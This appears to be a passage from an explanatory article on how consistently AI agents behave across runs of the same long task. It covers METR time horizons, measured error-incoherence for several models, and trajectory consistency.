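After the criticism, Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post, which the team had written more hastily than the paper. Another of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested the more precise name "cross-sample error-consistency". The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". In the corrected post, Hägele and colleagues clarify that the measure concerns the composition of errors, not their frequency. They describe the relationship between incoherence and intelligence as inconsistent and call their results only "a piece of evidence" about future failures. They still regard the increase in incoherence with longer reasoning and more actions as their most robust finding.

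### What completing a long task requires

Meanwhile, models have learned to complete much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures task length by how long a human expert would need. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

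METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than as one long task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent must keep track of its earlier attempts, build on its own decisions and avoid undoing its work.

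Small errors accumulate over long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it, an agent that makes a mistake on 5% of steps and never corrects one will succeed only 0.6% of the time. If it corrects nine in ten of its mistakes, it will succeed 61% of the time. Success on day-long tasks is good evidence that an agent either makes very few mistakes or corrects most of them before they do lasting damage. In either case, its actions within one run must work toward the same goal.

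That consistency may be a property of the whole process, including the agent's notes and software tests, and not of the model alone. A 27-hour horizon also does not mean that an agent stays on course for 27 hours, since METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions.

### Different runs of the same task

We can't tell from a model's long time horizon whether it would behave the same way in another run. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks of a given length and always fails the rest has a 50% success rate, and so does an agent that solves each task in half of its runs. But by the formula for software tests, the first agent's error-incoherence is zero and the second's is 50%.

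GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, fell between these extremes. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed each of the mixed tasks half the time, its error-incoherence would be about 17%.

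Later agents also succeed on many tasks only some of the time. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR researcher reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, but only four of them reliably. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran a Claude Sonnet model five times on each of 87 tasks. The model passed 24 tasks at least once and 12 every time.

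Success also seems to be less consistent on harder problems. *ORAgentBench* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro planning and optimisation problems and ran each one three times. Of the problems the model solved at least once, it solved 7 of the 18 easy ones and 1 of the 11 hard ones all three times.

These results are compatible with the growth in time horizons. As models improve, they begin to complete some tasks they always failed, and they become reliable at tasks they sometimes completed. The first change tends to raise error-incoherence and the second removes variation, so error-incoherence could rise or fall overall. Hägele and colleagues studied models from 2025 or earlier, so their study does not show which change has been larger since then.

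Two successful runs can also differ in how they reach the result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures trajectory consistency, whether an agent takes similar actions in a similar order, separately from whether it succeeds each time. For example, one run might produce a program that stores dates as text, and another might store them as numbers. Both programs may work, but parts of one would fail when combined with parts of the other. A grader that tests each program separately gives both full marks, so even training that made every run succeed would not necessarily make the runs consistent.
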